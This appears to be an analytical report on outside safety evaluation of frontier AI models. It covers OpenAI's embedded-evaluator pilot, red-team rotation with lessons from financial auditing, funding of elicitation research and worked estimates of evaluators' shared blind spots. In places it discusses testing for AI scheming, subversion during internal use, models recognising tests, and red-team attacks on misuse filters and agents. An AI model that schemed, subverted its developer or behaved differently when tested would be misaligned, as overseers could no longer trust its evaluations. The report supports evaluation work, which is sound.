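Apollo will publish two reports, one on training incentives and one on its other three claims. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but it can't ask for a removal merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how the redactions affect its conclusions. Transluce has editorial control too, subject to redactions, but it can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. The Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will get the complete version. Goodfire will publish what it learns as the work goes on.

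These terms are better than METR's five months earlier. When METR (2026) evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol under a standard confidentiality agreement, OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve its post. But Transluce's restriction on internal models leaves a large gap, because outsiders can't observe those models' behaviour themselves and the public won't learn from Transluce whether OpenAI's tests work on them.

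### How far do the four assessments overlap?

The descriptions allow a rough comparison of who will look at what.

| Question | Apollo | METR | Transluce | Goodfire |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does training produce misaligned behaviour? | Yes | Yes | – | Yes |
| Would OpenAI's tests reveal it? | Yes | Partly | Yes | – |
| Has it happened during internal use? | Yes | – | – | – |
| Would anyone notice, from a model's reasoning or through monitoring? | Yes | Partly, with more planned | – | – |

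Training gets the best coverage. Apollo will look at what training rewards, METR will search samples from one run and experiment on its checkpoints, and Goodfire will examine model internals. Comparing their findings would test whether different methods find different problems if all three studied the same run, but METR's assessment is limited to one run, and Apollo and Goodfire have wider or different assignments. If METR finds something that Apollo doesn't, the reason may be that Apollo was looking at another model.

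Transluce and Apollo both look at the quality of OpenAI's tests, but Transluce asks whether the tests would catch bad behaviour, while Apollo asks whether strong tests do bring it out. If Transluce found a weakness in the tests, Apollo would have good reason to distrust a result that showed no bad behaviour. Apollo can only use that finding if the two evaluators can talk to each other, or if OpenAI passes it on before Apollo finishes.

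Only Apollo is assigned to investigate subversion during internal use. If it misses an incident, no other evaluator is responsible for finding it. None of the four assignments covers dangerous capabilities such as hacking or biology, so four reassuring reports would provide no evidence about them.

Apollo and METR could also miss the same problems, because both will work partly from OpenAI's monitoring records. METR's own samples of transcripts should partly protect it from this.

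So the pilot is mainly a division of labour, with some overlap on training and on the quality of tests. That may be a reasonable way to begin, because the four organisations have different skills and OpenAI gets answers to more questions than if it had asked them all the same one. But the pilot provides much less protection against shared misses than readers might expect from four evaluators.

What evaluators find also depends on who decides what they test. In September 2026, two months before the pilot, OpenAI published four areas and seven principles for outside assessors (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*). One principle gives the company time to fix problems before publication. A developer that chooses the areas and agrees the scope of each assessment could leave out an awkward question without having to refuse a request. METR can set priorities within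 its assigned run, which reduces this problem, but OpenAI's agreement determines which run METR sees.

### Critics of the pilot

In September 2026 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised independent evaluators "employee-like access". Transluce says its access is not comparable to that. Several critics say the same of the pilot as a whole. According to Mowshowitz, they include former OpenAI safety researchers who find the conditions unacceptable.

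Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, objects in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that the assessors' scopes are very narrow. Von Arx adds that only two of the assessors seem to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. Apollo can talk freely only to people on an approved list. If anyone else at OpenAI approaches Apollo's staff, the staff must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation.

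Von Arx wants these conversations because employees "help you find your blind spots". Talking to staff is a separate method, and it can reveal things that no amount of testing would, such as a monitor that everybody on one team knows to be unreliable. It is less effective when the company approves the list of interviewees, because the evaluator then mostly hears from people the company has chosen, and an employee with doubts may not want to raise them if the company will know about the conversation.

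OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. Lama Ahmad, who leads OpenAI's work on outside assurance, said the company was giving deep access to some of its researchers' most sensitive tools and models. Assessors can ask to speak to people who aren't on the list. Mowshowitz shares the critics' complaint but adds that the partners are credible, the questions are valuable and nobody forced OpenAI to do this.

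The critics are right about the promise, but that doesn't settle whether broader access would make the evaluators' errors less alike. Employee-level access would let Apollo follow a clue from a training run to the monitoring records and then to the engineer who wrote the monitor. It would also make it easier for two organisations to investigate the same thing without negotiating a new scope. But it would increase the risk that all four evaluators pick up the company's assumptions.

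### Can anyone compare the results?

A serious objection to giving evaluators different methods is that their results may be impossible to compare. If one evaluator finds deception and another doesn't, the first may have a better method, or it may have tested a different version of the model, used a bigger budget, or made a scoring mistake.

The exchange between OpenAI and Anthropic had several problems of this kind. OpenAI warned that its results were not like-for-like comparisons. In one test of resistance to harmful requests, o3 and o4-mini appeared to do slightly better than the two Claude models. After reading many of the failures, OpenAI concluded that most of the difference came from errors by its automatic grader, which tended to mark Claude's more nuanced refusals as failures. Anthropic used software that didn't suit OpenAI's reasoning models very well, and relied on Claude models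 for much of the summarising and scoring. It left out o3-pro because its tools didn't support that model.

METR said that its measurement of how long a task GPT-5.6 Sol could complete depended heavily on its method. If METR could get noticeably different figures from the same runs, two organisations with different tasks and tools will surely disagree at times for reasons unrelated to the model.

Standard methods would remove much of this confusion, which is why developers like them. After the 2025 exercise, OpenAI wanted more standardisation, and its 2026 playbook is partly an attempt to provide it. But evaluators who use the same methods tend to miss the same problems.

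It would be better to duplicate some work deliberately. The evaluators could all run a small set of common tests on the same version of the model before moving on to their own methods. If their results on the common tests differ, someone's set-up is probably faulty, and they can find out whose before it affects anything else. If the results match, a later disagreement is more likely to come from the methods. If each evaluator spent three of their 20 working days on the common tests, this would take 15% of the total effort.

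A second form of duplication is to have two teams use the same unusual method on the same question. In the auditing game, fine-tuning seemed to be a weak method because it failed to catch Oak, until somebody tried it on the right task. Without a repeat, a developer might drop a method that works, or trust one that succeeded by luck. Repeating a method that needs deep access takes a lot of resources, so it makes most sense for results that would change a release decision.

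The common tests will have their own blind spots, but this does little harm if people use them only to check that everyone's equipment works.

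## Should red teams be rotated?

A red team, whose job is to attack a model or its safeguards, gets to know the system well if it tests every model from one developer, but it may also keep trying the same things. A developer that wants fresh ideas has three options:

- *Replace the organisation*, so that a different evaluator tests the next model.
- *Replace the staff*, so that the same evaluator sends different people.
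- *Add a fresh team* beside an experienced one.

### What a newcomer might change

Rotating red teams helps mostly over a series of models. Suppose a flaw carries over from each model to the next, and the developer's permanent red team has a blind spot that makes it miss the flaw every time. If a new team tests each release instead, and each has an independent 50% chance of noticing the flaw (a made-up figure), the chance that three teams in a row miss it is 12.5%. This gain disappears if every new team uses the same prompts and harness as the last.

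Financial auditors have argued about rotation for decades. *A structured literature review of empirical research on mandatory auditor rotation* (Florio, 2024) sets out both sides. Supporters think that newcomers are freer to object to earlier judgements, and that outgoing auditors take more care when they know a successor will review their work. An auditor who has to leave soon also has less to gain from pleasing the client. Another argument is that clients learn to predict what a long-serving auditor will check, much as an AI developer may come to know an evaluator's tests.

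Opponents reply that a new auditor may miss errors while still learning the business, and that nobody puts much effort into learning about a client they will soon lose. For an AI red team, the lost knowledge would include how the safety filters fit together, what the developer has already fixed, and which attacks nearly worked last time.

### Outside testers for banks

The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) requires a mild form of rotation in financial companies' *threat-led penetration tests*, in which testers imitate real attackers. A company that uses its own staff for these tests must hire external testers for every third test (Official Journal of the European Union, 2022). (Significant banks come under a separate rule.) Austria's financial regulator expects critical companies to run such a test every three years (FMA, *DORA*), so an outside team might come only once in nine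 years.

This arrangement keeps the in-house team's knowledge and guarantees an occasional outside tester, though not a different one each time. It is too early to tell how well it works, because DORA has applied only since January 2025 and three tests at that pace take at least six years. An AI developer that releases a new model every two months could follow the same one-in-three rule and have an outside team test its models twice a year.

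### What happened when auditors had to rotate

Financial auditing has a much longer record of rotation. Under EU rules, large listed companies, banks and insurers must normally change their audit firm after at most ten years, and the partner who leads the audit after at most seven.

Federsel (2024), in *Fresh-look effect of audit firm and audit partner rotations?*, tested whether new auditors look at different things. European auditors have to list the issues that needed most of their attention. Federsel compared these lists from year to year, using 6,103 annual observations of companies in 29 countries between 2018 and 2022. The lists changed considerably when a new firm took over, but only slightly when a new partner from the same firm did. The effect was limited to the year of the change. This result is the most relevant to shared blind spots, although a different list of issues doesn't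 show that the new auditor caught more errors.

New partners may change so little because they learn the job from the old ones. *On the Economics of Audit Partner Tenure and Rotation* (Gipper, Hail and Leuz, 2017) used confidential data from the US audit regulator on 3,333 companies, with 3,852 changes of partner and 431 changes of firm. At large clients, working hours suggested that incoming partners shadowed the outgoing ones before the handover. On average, the study found no decline in audit quality the longer a partner stayed, and little benefit from a new partner's fresh look. American partners have to leave a client after five years, which may be too soon for quality to slip.

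Changing firms was more disruptive. In the first year, the new firm was more likely to report a serious weakness in the client's financial controls, and the regulator was more likely to find fault with the audit. Gipper and colleagues attribute both to unfamiliarity with the client, but one would also hope that a fresh look leads to more reported weaknesses.

Some results are plainly unfavourable. Italy has required companies to change audit firms since 1975. *Are there adverse consequences of mandatory auditor rotation?* (Cameran, Marra and Pettinicchio, 2015) found that new firms there worked 17% more hours than normal in their first year and charged 16% less, then more than made up the discount later. The quality of the audited earnings was lower in the first three years than afterwards. South Korea required companies to rotate audit firms from 2006 to 2010. *The Effect of Mandatory Audit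 Firm Rotation on Audit Quality* (Kwon, Lim and Simnett, 2014) found no significant change in quality there, but higher fees and longer hours, even at companies that had not had to switch.

There are also favourable results, mostly for changing the partner. Lennox, Wu and Zhang's *Does mandatory rotation of audit partners improve audit quality?* examined the corrections that auditors in China made to companies' accounts and found better audits in the years immediately around a compulsory change of partner. A later study of Italy, summarised in Pettinicchio's *Empirical evidence* (2020), covered a period when rotation was compulsory for both partners and firms. Changing the partner seemed to improve quality, and changing the firm added nothing measurable.

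This result doesn't necessarily contradict Federsel's, because the two studies measured different things. A new firm could easily look in different places without producing more accurate accounts. Across 128 studies, Florio found that favourable and unfavourable results were about evenly balanced until 2015, and that a slight majority have been favourable since then. The results varied with the country, the method and the kind of rotation.

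Audit partners also find ways around rotation rules. According to *Audit partner tenure management and audit opinions*, many Chinese partners left a client voluntarily in their fourth year, one year before they had to, and came back a year later. They were less likely to issue a critical opinion just before the break and in the first two years after it, although the companies' reporting was getting worse. *Rotate back or not after mandatory audit partner rotation?* reports that partners who returned after a compulsory two-year break also tended to treat their former clients more favourably, so a short break evidently doesn't remove the effect of familiarity.

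### Rotation didn't stop false reports in Gujarat

The other argument for rotation is that it makes testers less dependent on the client, but the best experiment on dependence suggests that other remedies work better.

In the Indian state of Gujarat, industrial plants chose and paid the firms that audited their pollution. An audit firm could audit the same plant for at most three years in a row, but this rotation rule didn't keep the reports honest. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) had independent engineers repeat the auditors' measurements, and found that 29% of readings falsely put a plant within the legal limit. For airborne particles, the auditors reported that 93% of plants complied, whereas the engineers found that 41% did. Plants paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit, well below what the measurements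 would have cost at most of them, so auditors probably never took some of the readings.

Duflo and colleagues then changed the terms for a randomly chosen half of 473 plants:

1. The researchers assigned an auditor to each plant at random, and the plant had to accept it.
2. A central fund paid the auditor a fixed 45,000 rupees, enough to do the work properly.
3. Engineers made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the readings.
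4. In the second year, more accurate auditors earned more.

False reports of compliance fell by about 80%. The plants also cut their pollution, presumably because they expected the regulator to hear about it.

All four changes were introduced together, so the experiment can't show how much each contributed. Random assignment must also have given some plants an unfamiliar auditor, which may have had a small effect. But some audit firms worked under the old and new terms at the same time, and the same firm was 18 percentage points less likely to report compliance under the new terms, a difference that new people can't explain. Reported pollution also jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests that the bonus had its own effect, although Duflo and colleagues had no randomised comparison for that part.

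AI evaluators aren't known to invent results, so they have less room to improve. A developer that picks a new red team for every release could also make red teams more dependent on it, because each new team would hope to be invited back. To reduce that dependence, it makes more sense to change who chooses the team, who pays it and who checks its work. One such check, repeating a random 20% of an evaluator's clean tests, would be fairly easy to arrange.

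### What continuity has done for AI red teams

Published experience with AI safeguards favours keeping the same red team. In September 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI both described repeated testing by UK AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI.

Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes how the two institutes tested several versions of Anthropic's misuse filters over about a year, before and after release. One of their attacks led Anthropic to redesign the filters' structure instead of fixing a single vulnerability. Anthropic concluded that sustained work lets outside teams build expertise in a system and find more complex weaknesses than a single evaluation would.

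According to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), UK AISI began testing OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse in May 2025 and continued through two product releases, ending with GPT-5 in August. The teams met about once a week. UK AISI would attack a prototype, OpenAI would strengthen it, and UK AISI would test it again. This produced more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports.

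CAISI's work on an OpenAI agent, a model that carries out tasks on a computer, is probably the clearest case for persistence. CAISI had early access to the agent, which helped it understand the design, and later found two security flaws in the released version. At first CAISI thought attackers couldn't use them. After more analysis it found a way to combine them with another kind of attack, and the combination worked about half the time. A team that had moved on after its first conclusion would have reported two harmless flaws. (OpenAI fixed the problem within one business day.)

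None of this evidence comes from a comparison with a new team. The institutes had unusually deep access, and a new team with the same access might have found many of the same things, perhaps more slowly. The accounts also come from the developers, who have an interest in presenting the collaboration as a success.

Keeping the same red team also makes one important result hard to interpret. Towards the end of the summer, UK AISI needed sophisticated techniques to find universal attacks, and it judged that OpenAI's safeguards had become substantially stronger. They probably had, since OpenAI had spent months fixing what UK AISI found. But a team that runs low on ideas will also find fewer attacks. If a new team struggled just as much, that would be good evidence that the safeguards had improved, but if it succeeded quickly, that would show that they had improved mainly against UK AISI.

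### How many red teams are there to rotate?

Rotation requires multiple qualified teams, and few exist, though nobody seems to have published a count. The AI Evaluator Forum has twelve member organisations, but they specialise in different risks, so a developer looking for a new team to test biological safeguards might have only two or three to choose from.

Switching to a different organisation may not bring in very different people either. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) describes a small, close-knit field in which an Anthropic employee had recently left for METR, and a lead investigator of the Hugging Face incident was married to a man who later joined the board of OpenAI's foundation. Curi also mentions larger contractors, such as Booz Allen, that evaluate AI systems for clients. They could add to the supply of evaluators if they learned to test frontier models,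 and they would probably bring different habits.

Developers can't simply lower the entry requirements for testers. OpenAI's *Advancing AI safety through state and federal action* argues that testing frontier models takes expertise, resources and access that no US state could fully replicate. OpenAI was making a case for federal testing, but the point about scarcity is fair. Banks have a similar problem because DORA allows only testers with a strong reputation and proven expertise in red-teaming, as the unofficial guide DORA TLPT explains.

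Each change of team also requires new contracts, security vetting, accounts, and weeks of learning how the system works. Large organisations can handle this more easily. *Auditor Concentration after a Regulatory Experiment*, a 2026 seminar abstract, notes that compulsory rotation could create opportunities for smaller audit firms or favour those with more resources for winning clients. Small AI evaluators could face the same disadvantage if they had to compete for a new developer every few months.

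### One fresh team per release

A rough count shows how quickly the burden of full rotation grows. Suppose a developer releases six models a year and has four red teams test each one. Suppose also that a new team needs four weeks of onboarding, while a team that tested the previous model needs one week to catch up, and that twelve organisations are qualified for the work, which is a generous number. These figures are all assumptions, since nobody has published real ones.

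With one fresh team per release, the newcomer replaces whichever team has served longest, so each team stays for four releases.

| | Onboarding per year | New placements per year | Releases a team sits out before it returns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same four teams | 24 team-weeks | 0 | – |
| One fresh team per release | 42 team-weeks | 6 | 8 |
| Four fresh teams per release | 96 team-weeks | 24 | 2 |

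Full rotation takes more than twice as much onboarding as one fresh team per release. If a new team needed only two weeks, the gap would shrink to 48 team-weeks versus 30. The count probably overstates the onboarding that full rotation needs, because a team that returns after missing two releases will remember some of what it learned, though that also means it isn't very fresh. If only one team is replaced per release, a team misses eight releases, or about 16 months, before it returns.

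Full rotation has a drawback that the table leaves out, which is that nobody who tested the last model is there to check whether the developer really fixed its flaws. If only one team is replaced, three of the four still know the system. That seems better for most developers. The new team should come from a different organisation, since new staff from the same one are likely to inherit its habits. It would also help for the new team to work alone for the first week or so before reading the other teams' notes. Otherwise it may learn where to look from its predecessors, as the incoming audit partners did.

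Replacing every team at once makes more sense when they have all missed something serious, or when outsiders have good reason to doubt their independence.

Public bug bounties, which pay anyone who reports a weakness, are a cheaper way to bring in new testers. In Anthropic's experience, they produce many varied reports, while specialist teams find the subtler problems. Bounty hunters need far less onboarding, but they generally have to test the model without access to its internals and may not see it until after release.

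## What would independent funding of elicitation research buy?

Changing the red team achieves little if the new one knows only the same published elicitation techniques, because those techniques limit what either team can find. Research on elicitation can give all evaluators better techniques, most of which they can use without any new access to a model.

There is some evidence that different evaluators leave out the same methods. *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents* (Wei, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) compared seven earlier projects that had tested models' hacking ability. Three of these assessed frontier models: OpenAI's tests of o3 and o4-mini, Anthropic's of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and a joint British and American test of o1. These three gave the model 10 to 30 tries at each task. But none of the seven had the model rewrite its instructions after a failure, train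 on its own successes or redesign its workflow, all of which an attacker could do.

The developer may also know better techniques than outsiders. It can train a model to work well in its own harness, and *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (2026) cites evidence that developers' later training lowers models' scores in open-source harnesses. However, METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) found no clear disadvantage for outsiders. Claude Opus 4.5 did about as well in a very simple METR harness as in Anthropic's Claude Code, and GPT-5 did no better in OpenAI's Codex than in another METR harness. METR could test only the harnesses that developers release, and a developer might have better ones for internal use.

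### How much technique matters

An early attempt to put numbers on this was Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*. They examined fourteen ways to improve a finished model, such as tools, prompts and harnesses, and estimated a *compute-equivalent gain* for most of them:

compute-equivalent gain = *C*′ / *C*

Here *C* is the computing used to train the model, and *C*′ is how much an unimproved model would have needed to perform as well as the improved one. Most of the gains were above 5 and some were above 20. Any extra fine-tuning typically used less than 1% of the original training computing. Teaching a model to use a web browser, for example, gave a gain of more than 13 on one set of questions, with fine-tuning that used about 0.01% of that computing. Choosing the best of 100 answers to maths problems gave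 a gain of more than 26, but made each answer about 200 times as expensive.

Davidson and colleagues took these figures from other people's experiments, and each applies only to particular tasks. Web browsing and step-by-step reasoning are also now standard, so evaluators can't gain much by adding them again.

Newer experiments measure how much there is still to gain from better elicitation. In *Evaluating AI cyber capabilities with crowdsourced elicitation*, Petrov and Volkov (2025) describe earlier work by their organisation, the nonprofit Palisade Research, on a set of hacking puzzles. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) tested models with bigger token budgets and more chances to submit an answer. UK AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports how budgets affect the length of hacking task, measured in human working time,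 that a model completes 80% of the time. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026) compared three harnesses on general research tasks, and *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* (Golev, 2026) compared three on tasks for coding agents.

| Change | Type of task | Effect | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five weeks of elicitation work with GPT-4o | Hacking puzzles | 92%, against an earlier 40% | Petrov and Volkov |
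| 50 million tokens instead of 2.5 million | Hacking | About 14 hours instead of 2 | UK AISI |
| 10 million tokens instead of 1 million | Advanced maths | +11.7 points | McFadyen and colleagues |
| 30 million tokens instead of 16 million | Software engineering | +0.3 points | McFadyen and colleagues |
| Best of three harnesses instead of the worst, Claude Opus 4.7 | General research | +28 points | Starace |
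| One harness instead of another, two models | Coding agents | 0–8 points | Golev |

The gains are large where the usual method was poor and small where evaluators had already done the obvious things. Some of the large figures are also shaky. The maths result comes from 12 problems. Starace's 28-point gap leaves out runs spoiled by a software fault, and counting those as failures reduces it to 14 points. One of the three harnesses also had different web tools.

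Buying more tokens takes no research, but UK AISI found that success at hacking rises by about the same amount each time the token budget doubles, so each equal gain costs twice as much as the last. Better technique can lower that cost. Golev's harnesses had similar success rates, but some used up to 40 times as many tokens per solved task as others.

The most dramatic claim concerns ARC-AGI-3, a set of games that a model has to work out without instructions. ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) reports a score of 30.2% for that model, which was tested at only one reasoning setting because the testing window was short. In August 2026 the chipmaker NVIDIA reported 100% with Opus 5 in a harness with a long-term memory and a supervisor that detects when the model is stuck. NVIDIA warns against attributing the difference to the harness, because it used a different reasoning setting and test set-up,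 and only the public games.

A technique that does well on known games may also fail on new ones. EconoTimes' *AI Models Improved Agent Harnesses but Not Reliably on Unfamiliar Games* describes an experiment in which language models improved harnesses using some of the ARC-AGI-3 games. On games they had not used, the average gain was 2.8 points, with a margin of error from a 1.4-point loss to a 7.4-point gain.

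### UK AISI's protocol for elicitation experiments

Researchers can easily mistake a lucky result or a repaired bug for a better technique. If a researcher introduces a new prompt and fixes a broken tool on the same day, and the score rises from 20% to 50%, the prompt may have contributed nothing to the increase.

UK AISI's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*, which AISI's *Science of Evaluations* page dates to July 2025, is a checklist for avoiding such mistakes. Researchers are supposed to:

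1. Choose a suitable baseline and a type of analysis, and run a small pilot study.
2. Keep information about the final test tasks from leaking into the development of the technique.
3. Find and fix glaring failures, make sure the model is using its tools properly, and try the available prompting techniques thoroughly.
4. Write up results in a consistent format, including the techniques that didn't work.

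The last step, reporting failed attempts, may be the most valuable for outside researchers. If one team spends a month on a harness that achieves nothing and never reports it, three other teams may repeat the work. UK AISI introduced this rule for its own staff, but a research fund could require all its grantees to publish their failures.

UK AISI calls elicitation "part science, part craft" and treats the more creative parts of the checklist as norms that will change. It also uses elicitation to represent different attackers. For example, a novice with little money could not run a large group of cooperating agents, so a score from such a group would overestimate what the novice could do.

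A common harness makes evaluators more alike than a common protocol does, because a protocol mostly specifies how to test an idea and evaluators still choose which ideas to test.

### Open-weight models as a test bed

Independent researchers don't need a developer's permission to study an open-weight model. They can read its activations, fine-tune it, and repeat an experiment years later on the same version. They can also plant a hidden ability and see which techniques find it, as in *The Elicitation Game*.

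Wei and colleagues used Qwen2.5-32B-Coder, an open-weight model, to study how far an attacker could improve a hacking agent without outside help. They tried five techniques: more attempts, more steps per attempt, prompts the model rewrote after failing, workflows the model redesigned, and *self-training*. In self-training, the model tries practice tasks and the researchers fine-tune it on its successful solutions. With eight hours on one high-end AI chip, they could raise the score on a set of hacking puzzles by more than 40% relative to the baseline, which is like going from 50% to over 70%.

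Of the five techniques, only self-training requires changing the model's weights. An evaluator with black-box access could try the other four on a closed model right away.

Whether they would work there is less certain. UK AISI says that current elicitation methods often transfer poorly between models and tasks. In Starace's experiment, a harness that divides the work among a planner, an actor and a rater beat a simple loop on the harder tasks with Claude models, but not with GPT-5.5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro. In METR's preliminary measurements, Opus 4.5 likewise seems to do better in the simpler of its two main harnesses, and GPT-5 in the more complex one.

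The best open-weight models are also some months behind the best closed ones. McFadyen and colleagues found that newer models usually score higher with large budgets, partly by solving harder tasks. Davidson and colleagues had noticed earlier that many techniques start working only when models are large enough. A researcher could therefore try a technique on an open-weight model, see no improvement, and drop it even though it would have worked on a frontier model.

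Simple techniques seem to carry over better. Letting Anthropic and OpenAI models submit several answers raised average scores on all five benchmarks where McFadyen and colleagues tried it. Some of this gain came from telling the model whether each answer was right, which real users often can't do. Faults may carry over too, since each of Golev's harnesses tended to fail in the same way with both models.

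So a sensible plan is to develop techniques on open-weight models and then check the most promising ones on the closed model. Ordinary black-box access is enough to check prompts and harnesses, but checking a new method of fine-tuning or reading activations would still require the developer's cooperation.

### Who pays now

Philanthropists pay for much of this field. *New Support Through The Audacious Project* (2024) announced about $17 million for METR, out of $38 million for joint work with the research organisation RAND. METR plans to spend about $71 million in commitments, announced in August 2026, on a wide range of work, including autonomous capabilities, monitoring systems and incident investigations. Epoch AI is a nonprofit that studies AI progress, and its *Funders* page lists $22.7 million from the philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving in October 2026.

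Governments also provide funding. UK AISI does its own elicitation research and supports METR, which earns a small part of its income from a contract with the EU's AI Office. The largest industry sum is Anthropic and Accenture's planned investment in embedded evaluation.

None of these funders says how much goes to elicitation research, but the share would not need to be large. If a researcher costs $300,000 a year including computing (a guess), a team of ten would cost $3 million a year, or about 4% of METR's new commitments.

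Several evaluators refuse developers' money. METR can't even take donations from employees of frontier companies. The AI Evaluator Forum wants embedded evaluators to have no other significant business with frontier companies and no payment that depends on what they find. But METR and Transluce rely on developers for free tokens or computing. As elicitation comes to depend on runs of 50 or 100 million tokens, this help becomes harder to give up. Independent funders could reduce the dependence by paying for computing as well as salaries, as Coefficient Giving did with a separate $600,000 grant to Epoch in July 2026.

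Bak-Coleman objects that even donor-funded evaluators may not be independent, because the AEF-1 standard lets their donors have undisclosed stakes in AI companies. He also describes a pattern of billionaires investing in AI companies while funding the charities that set up evaluators. This is less of a problem for positive results in elicitation research, since other people can run the technique and see if it works. But donors still influence which projects happen, and checking the results of funded projects doesn't correct for that.

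### Grants, prizes and levies

Grants pay researchers before they have results, which suits slow work and makes it easier to admit failure. But a few people choose the projects, and if those people favour one approach, the field will too.

Prizes let the organiser pay for a result without having to guess who will produce it. *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (2023) describes a proposal to reward members of the public for finding, among other things, capabilities that a developer's internal tests missed.

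Petrov and Volkov of Palisade tried something similar in March 2025. They offered $7,500 in prizes for AI agents in a 48-hour hacking contest that human teams also entered. Four of the seven agents solved 19 of the 20 challenges, far more than the organisers had expected. Palisade had invited nine security start-ups and none accepted, but another start-up and three individuals asked to enter. The contest therefore attracted people whom Palisade would not have thought to fund.

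It was less good at identifying the best technique. One team had spent about 500 hours on its harness and another had spent 17, but both solved 19 challenges. Palisade's entry, an ordinary copy of Claude Code with a suitable prompt, also solved 19. In a harder contest a week later, the 500-hour harness solved 20 of 62 challenges and Palisade's Claude Code solved 5, largely because Palisade had not designed it to connect to other machines. The prize money also could not have paid for the work, since the whole $7,500 would have come to only $15 an hour for the 500-hour team.

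A prize for beating a published score would need stricter rules. Entrants should use the same model version and token budget, and the organisers should test their techniques on new tasks. Otherwise the prize may go to whoever spent the most or fitted the known tasks most closely. Payment would also depend on the finding, and the AI Evaluator Forum wants embedded evaluators to refuse payments of that kind. Paying outsiders this way seems acceptable if the organisers can reproduce the result, but those outsiders shouldn't also judge whether the model is safe.

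*Levies* would make developers pay into a common fund that they don't control, much like the central fund that paid auditors in Gujarat. If developers had combined annual revenue of $100 billion (an invented figure), a 0.01% levy would raise $10 million a year. A developer couldn't stop paying after an embarrassing result, and donors' investments would matter less. But a levy probably requires a law, and whoever distributes the money would have the same power over the field as a large grant-maker. Nobody seems to have tried a levy for AI evaluation.

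Grants look like the best way to start, because they can pay for negative results and need no legislation. A small prize could then test whether outsiders can beat the grantees.

### When everyone adopts the best technique

Successful techniques spread quickly. NVIDIA borrowed ideas from another team's harness, VISTA, for its ARC-AGI-3 set-up. Strands Agents' *Our production SDK hit 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3* reports nearly the same score with the same model, in a harness whose code anyone can use.

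Publishing a better elicitation technique helps each evaluator but can hurt the group if everyone switches to it. Suppose four evaluators each use a different technique that misses half of all dangerous abilities, independently of the others. Together they miss 6.25% (0.5⁴). If they all switch to a published technique that misses 20%, each evaluator misses fewer abilities, but the group now misses 20% because they all miss the same ones. If they had added the new technique and kept their own, the group would have missed about 1.25% (0.2 × 0.5⁴), assuming the new technique's misses were also independent.

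Real evaluators already share many tools. If the four old techniques had a common blind spot of 30%, even switching completely would be an improvement. So publishing better techniques is probably still worthwhile, especially if evaluators have enough time to use them alongside their own. With less than a week to test, most would have to choose between the new techniques and their own.

A fund could also pay separate teams to try competing approaches, such as building harnesses, fine-tuning, and having AI models search for better prompts. The fund would have to judge each approach by what it finds that the standard technique misses. If it looked only at average scores, it would soon drop every approach except the leading one. Some of the money would go to techniques that never find anything new.

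Evaluators could instead keep some methods secret, as they often do with their test questions. This would also keep attackers from copying the methods. But outsiders couldn't tell whether a surprising result came from the model or from a mistake, and the developer would have trouble fixing a problem it couldn't reproduce. Secrecy may not hold attackers back for long, given how much Wei and colleagues achieved in eight hours of computing.

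A compromise would be to publish the score, token budget and controls immediately, let a second evaluator rerun the method in confidence, and release the method itself after six months. If the developer releases a model every two months, most evaluators would test about three models without the better technique. That delay might be acceptable for a modest improvement, but not for a technique that shows that a deployed model is far more dangerous than anyone thought.

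## Which mix would buy the most, and how could anyone tell that it worked?

A developer that can take on four external evaluators has to decide what access each one gets and what each one does with it. The earlier example of four black-box evaluators with a shared blind spot can help with that decision if it also includes other kinds of evaluator. All the figures are still invented.

The black-box evaluators all miss the same 20% of dangerous properties, and each independently misses 12.5% of the rest. Suppose that evaluators with deep access (to a model's internals, to fine-tuning, or to both) all miss the same 5%, which falls within that 20%, and that each independently misses 10% of the rest. One deep-access evaluator then misses 14.5% overall (0.05 + 0.95 × 0.1), about half of the 30% that a black-box evaluator misses.

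If one deep evaluator works alongside three black-box ones, a property can escape all four in three ways:

- It is in the deep evaluators' blind spot, where nobody can find it (5.0%).
- It is elsewhere in the black-box blind spot, and the deep evaluator happens to miss it (0.15 × 0.1, or 1.5%).
- It is in neither blind spot, and all four happen to miss it (0.8 × 0.125³ × 0.1, or 0.02%).

The total is 6.5%, compared with 20.0% for four black-box evaluators. Replacing a black-box evaluator with a second deep one cuts the 1.5% to 0.15% but leaves the 5.0% unchanged, so the total falls only to 5.2%. With four deep evaluators, the total is 5.0%.

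To get much lower, the group needs someone who can find things that deep evaluators can't. One candidate is an evaluator who reads training records, such as what the developer rewarded and how the model behaved during training. Apollo Research's *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026) lists four claims that Apollo will test at OpenAI, and the first is that training did not reward subversion. An evaluator can check that claim without running the model, so it doesn't matter whether the model recognises tests.

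Suppose the evaluator who reads training records misses 40% of dangerous properties, independently of the others. One deep evaluator and two black-box ones together miss 6.6%, so adding this evaluator leaves 2.7% that all four miss.

The table also shows the chance that a model is dangerous after four clean reports, assuming the chance was 20% before them. It gives the yearly chance of a serious security breach too, assuming each organisation with deep access or training records adds 2%.

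| Mix | All four miss | Still dangerous after four clean reports | Breach in a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 black-box | 20.0% | 4.8% | – |
| 3 black-box, 1 records | 8.1% | 2.0% | 2.0% |
| 3 black-box, 1 deep | 6.5% | 1.6% | 2.0% |
| 2 black-box, 2 deep | 5.2% | 1.3% | 4.0% |
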